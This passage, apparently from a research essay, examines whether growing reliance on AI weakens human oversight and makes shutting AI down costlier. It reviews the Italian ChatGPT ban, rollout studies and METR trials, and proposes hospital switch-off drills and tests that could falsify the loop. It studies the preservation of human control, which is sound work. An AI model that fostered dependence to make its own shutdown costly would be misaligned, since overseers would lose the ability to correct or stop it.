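| Users | 88,022 in Italy, France and Portugal | Over 36,000 in Italy, Austria, France and Spain |
| Time observed during the ban | Four weeks | Four working days |
| Main measure | Number of contributions a week | Whether a user produced anything that day |
| Overall effect on output | Down 6.4% | No significant change |
| Effect on less experienced users | Down 15.2% | About 8% more likely to produce something |

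The length of the study can't fully explain the different results. Bonabi and colleagues argue that four days is too short to see the effect, but their own estimates show a fall of about 8% in the first week. They also defined inexperience more narrowly, as the newest quarter of accounts, while Kreitmeir and Raschky included every account opened since the start of 2017, about half of them. The results also depend on the choice of measure. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), an earlier version of Kreitmeir and Raschky's paper, reported fewer software releases in the first two working days, followed by a quick recovery.

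The teams also disagree about what the ban removed. Bonabi and colleagues state that no rival general-purpose chatbot was available in these countries at the time, while Kreitmeir and Raschky write that Claude and Bard remained accessible. Both teams note that programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. Kreitmeir and Raschky also found a sudden rise in attempts to bypass the ban with tools that hide a user's location. The experiment therefore shows the effect of making one product harder to reach, and withdrawing AI completely might have a larger effect.

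The result most relevant to the proposed cascade concerns code review and discussion, which help programmers catch one another's mistakes. If ChatGPT had been crowding out this work, the ban might have increased it. Bonabi and colleagues found no significant change during the ban, and their margin of error excludes a rise of more than about 4%. After access returned, this activity was 9.6% above its level before the ban. Neither result suggests that AI was weakening oversight. However, ChatGPT was only four months old when the ban began, so programmers' skills had little time to fade.

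Overall, output returned to its earlier level once the ban ended. Bonabi and colleagues report that novices had not fully recovered four weeks later, although no group's output differed significantly from its earlier level. The study tested for recovery, but not precisely enough to detect a slow return.

Investors' reactions give a different kind of estimate. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found that Italian firms with more exposure to the technology had a market reaction about 9% worse than other firms during the ban. This measures the expected cost of losing access, so it bears on the direct route from dependence to shutdown cost. Nine percent seems large for losing a new chatbot for four weeks. Investors may have feared a longer ban, or something else may have affected the same firms.

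### Rollouts and randomised trials

When a company introduces AI to one team at a time, the teams still waiting serve as a comparison group. The support firm introduced its system this way, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that access raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15%. That is an effect on output, but a staggered rollout could also identify the first link if the firm regularly tested everyone's unaided work. The tests would have to take place before the last team received the system, while there was still a comparison group.

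The same rollout shows that reliance can grow without a clear benefit. By the fifth month, the agents who were initially least inclined to follow the suggestions were following them over 50% more often. The best agents increased their use as quickly as others, although the suggestions slightly lowered the quality of their conversations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that some may be relying on the system too much.

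Randomised trials give stronger evidence of causation, if people agree to take part. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, tried to measure how much AI speeds up experienced open-source developers. The developers submitted tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. In the first trial, in early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI. The second began in August 2025 and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Returning developers were 18% faster with AI and new recruits 4% faster, but the margin of error for each estimate included zero.

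METR considers the new figures unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and one participant completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. The cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably contributed.

The missing tasks could severely distort the result. Suppose AI saves 10% of the time on 60 tasks and 70% on 40 others, all of equal length. The average saving is 34%, but if developers withheld the second group, the trial would measure only 10%. Dependence on AI can therefore cause a trial to underestimate the harm of withdrawing it, because the work that would suffer most is left out. The refusals are still informative, however, and a study could record how much people would need to be paid to do each task without AI.

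METR is considering shorter and more intensive trials, higher pay, fixed tasks, and assigning each developer, instead of each task, to work with or without AI. Assigning by developer would suit the first link best, because skills fade over months and not within a task. But people who are unwilling to give up AI for that long would be harder to recruit.

Trials of learning already test unaided skill directly. The trial that found the 17% decline among students using GPT-4 also tested a version of the tool that gave hints instead of answers, and *The enrichment paradox* reports that this version eliminated the decline. The strength of the first link therefore depends on how the tool works, so no single number will describe it.

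### Switching AI off on purpose

Planned drills could test whether weaker oversight makes shutdown more disruptive. Outages barely test this link because nobody has to find a fault. Organisers could plant an error in the output for one scanner and see whether staff notice it, trace it and stop only the affected part. They could measure the disruption by the number of scans left waiting and the time until normal service resumes.

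The organisers could separate the effects of oversight and dependence by choosing hospitals that rely on AI to a similar degree and training a random half of them to trace faults. If the trained hospitals then had lower shutdown costs, the difference would be an effect of oversight. The study would need about 36 hospitals in each group to detect a 20% reduction, if shutdown costs typically varied by 30% between similar hospitals.

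A longer version could test the return link, from shutdown cost to dependence. The organisers would randomly give some hospitals a tested fallback, such as a contract with a neighbouring hospital, and count how many new uses of AI every hospital adopts over the next two years. If a high shutdown cost encourages dependence, the hospitals with a fallback should adopt fewer. But the fallback might make AI feel safer and lead them to adopt more, in which case the link would be stabilising.

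Drills also change what they measure, because staff who practise working without AI get better at it. *The enrichment paradox* reports simulations in which periodic AI failures raised human capability 2.7-fold. A first, unannounced drill would therefore give the best estimate of how well a hospital's staff normally work without AI, and later drills would show how much practice helps. For safety, the AI system could continue reading urgent scans in the background and alert a separate doctor to anything dangerous, but the drill would then not show the worst harms of a real shutdown.

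### From one workplace to a society

An effect that is large for one person can shrink as it passes through an organisation. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026) examined more than 100,000 developers and found that successive AI coding tools together raised coding activity by 180%, but the number of projects by only 50% and releases by 30%. Similarly, if a few experts check everyone's difficult cases, a hospital's ability to notice errors could decline less than the skill of its individual radiologists.

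The effects of a shutdown can also grow with its scale. A hospital in a drill can send scans to its neighbours, and Italian programmers during the ban could ask colleagues in France. If every hospital lost the same AI system on the same day, the neighbours would need help too, so a drill at one hospital would underestimate the disruption from a national shutdown.

Small errors in the estimated strength of each link can produce a large error in the loop gain, which is the product of those strengths. If each of the three links has an estimated strength of 0.8 but the true strengths are all 0.6, the loop gain is 0.216 instead of 0.512. If the true strengths are all 1.0, the loop no longer recovers. An error of 25% in each link is modest compared with the differences between the Italian studies' findings, which conflicted on the direction of an effect.

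The links may also strengthen as dependence grows, as in the earlier example, where the gain rose from zero to 1 as the system approached the threshold. Studies should therefore include the organisations that already depend most on AI, although these are also the least likely to agree to a switch-off.

### Findings that would count against the cascade

The proposed cascade makes several separate claims, and a different result would count against each:

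| Claim | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Dependence weakens oversight | After years of handing most of a task to AI, staff still find planted errors and trace faults as well as comparable staff who did the work themselves |
| Weaker oversight makes shutdown costlier | Training improves fault tracing but does not make drills less disruptive |
| Costlier shutdown increases dependence | Hospitals with a fallback adopt as many new uses of AI as hospitals without one |
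| The links form a strong loop | Disturbances fade just as quickly when all the links are intact as when one is cut |
| The loop has a threshold | Even heavily dependent organisations recover along the same path by which they declined |

A null result is evidence against a claim only if the study could have detected an effect large enough to matter. The outage results from the support firm weigh against the first claim as it applies to workers who remain in charge, but they are too imprecise to rule it out. If the second claim failed, only the direct loop between dependence and shutdown cost could remain.

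The lack of a collapse so far is weak evidence against a threshold, and a rise in dependence while oversight declines is equally weak evidence for one.

Someone who believes that the links act only during a collapse could explain away almost any result obtained beforehand. To test this version of the hypothesis, they would have to study smaller collapses that have already happened, such as those at firms that lost their experts and then found that they could not safely stop their software. If dependence did not rise faster in those firms after the experts left than in similar firms that kept theirs, that would also be evidence against this version.
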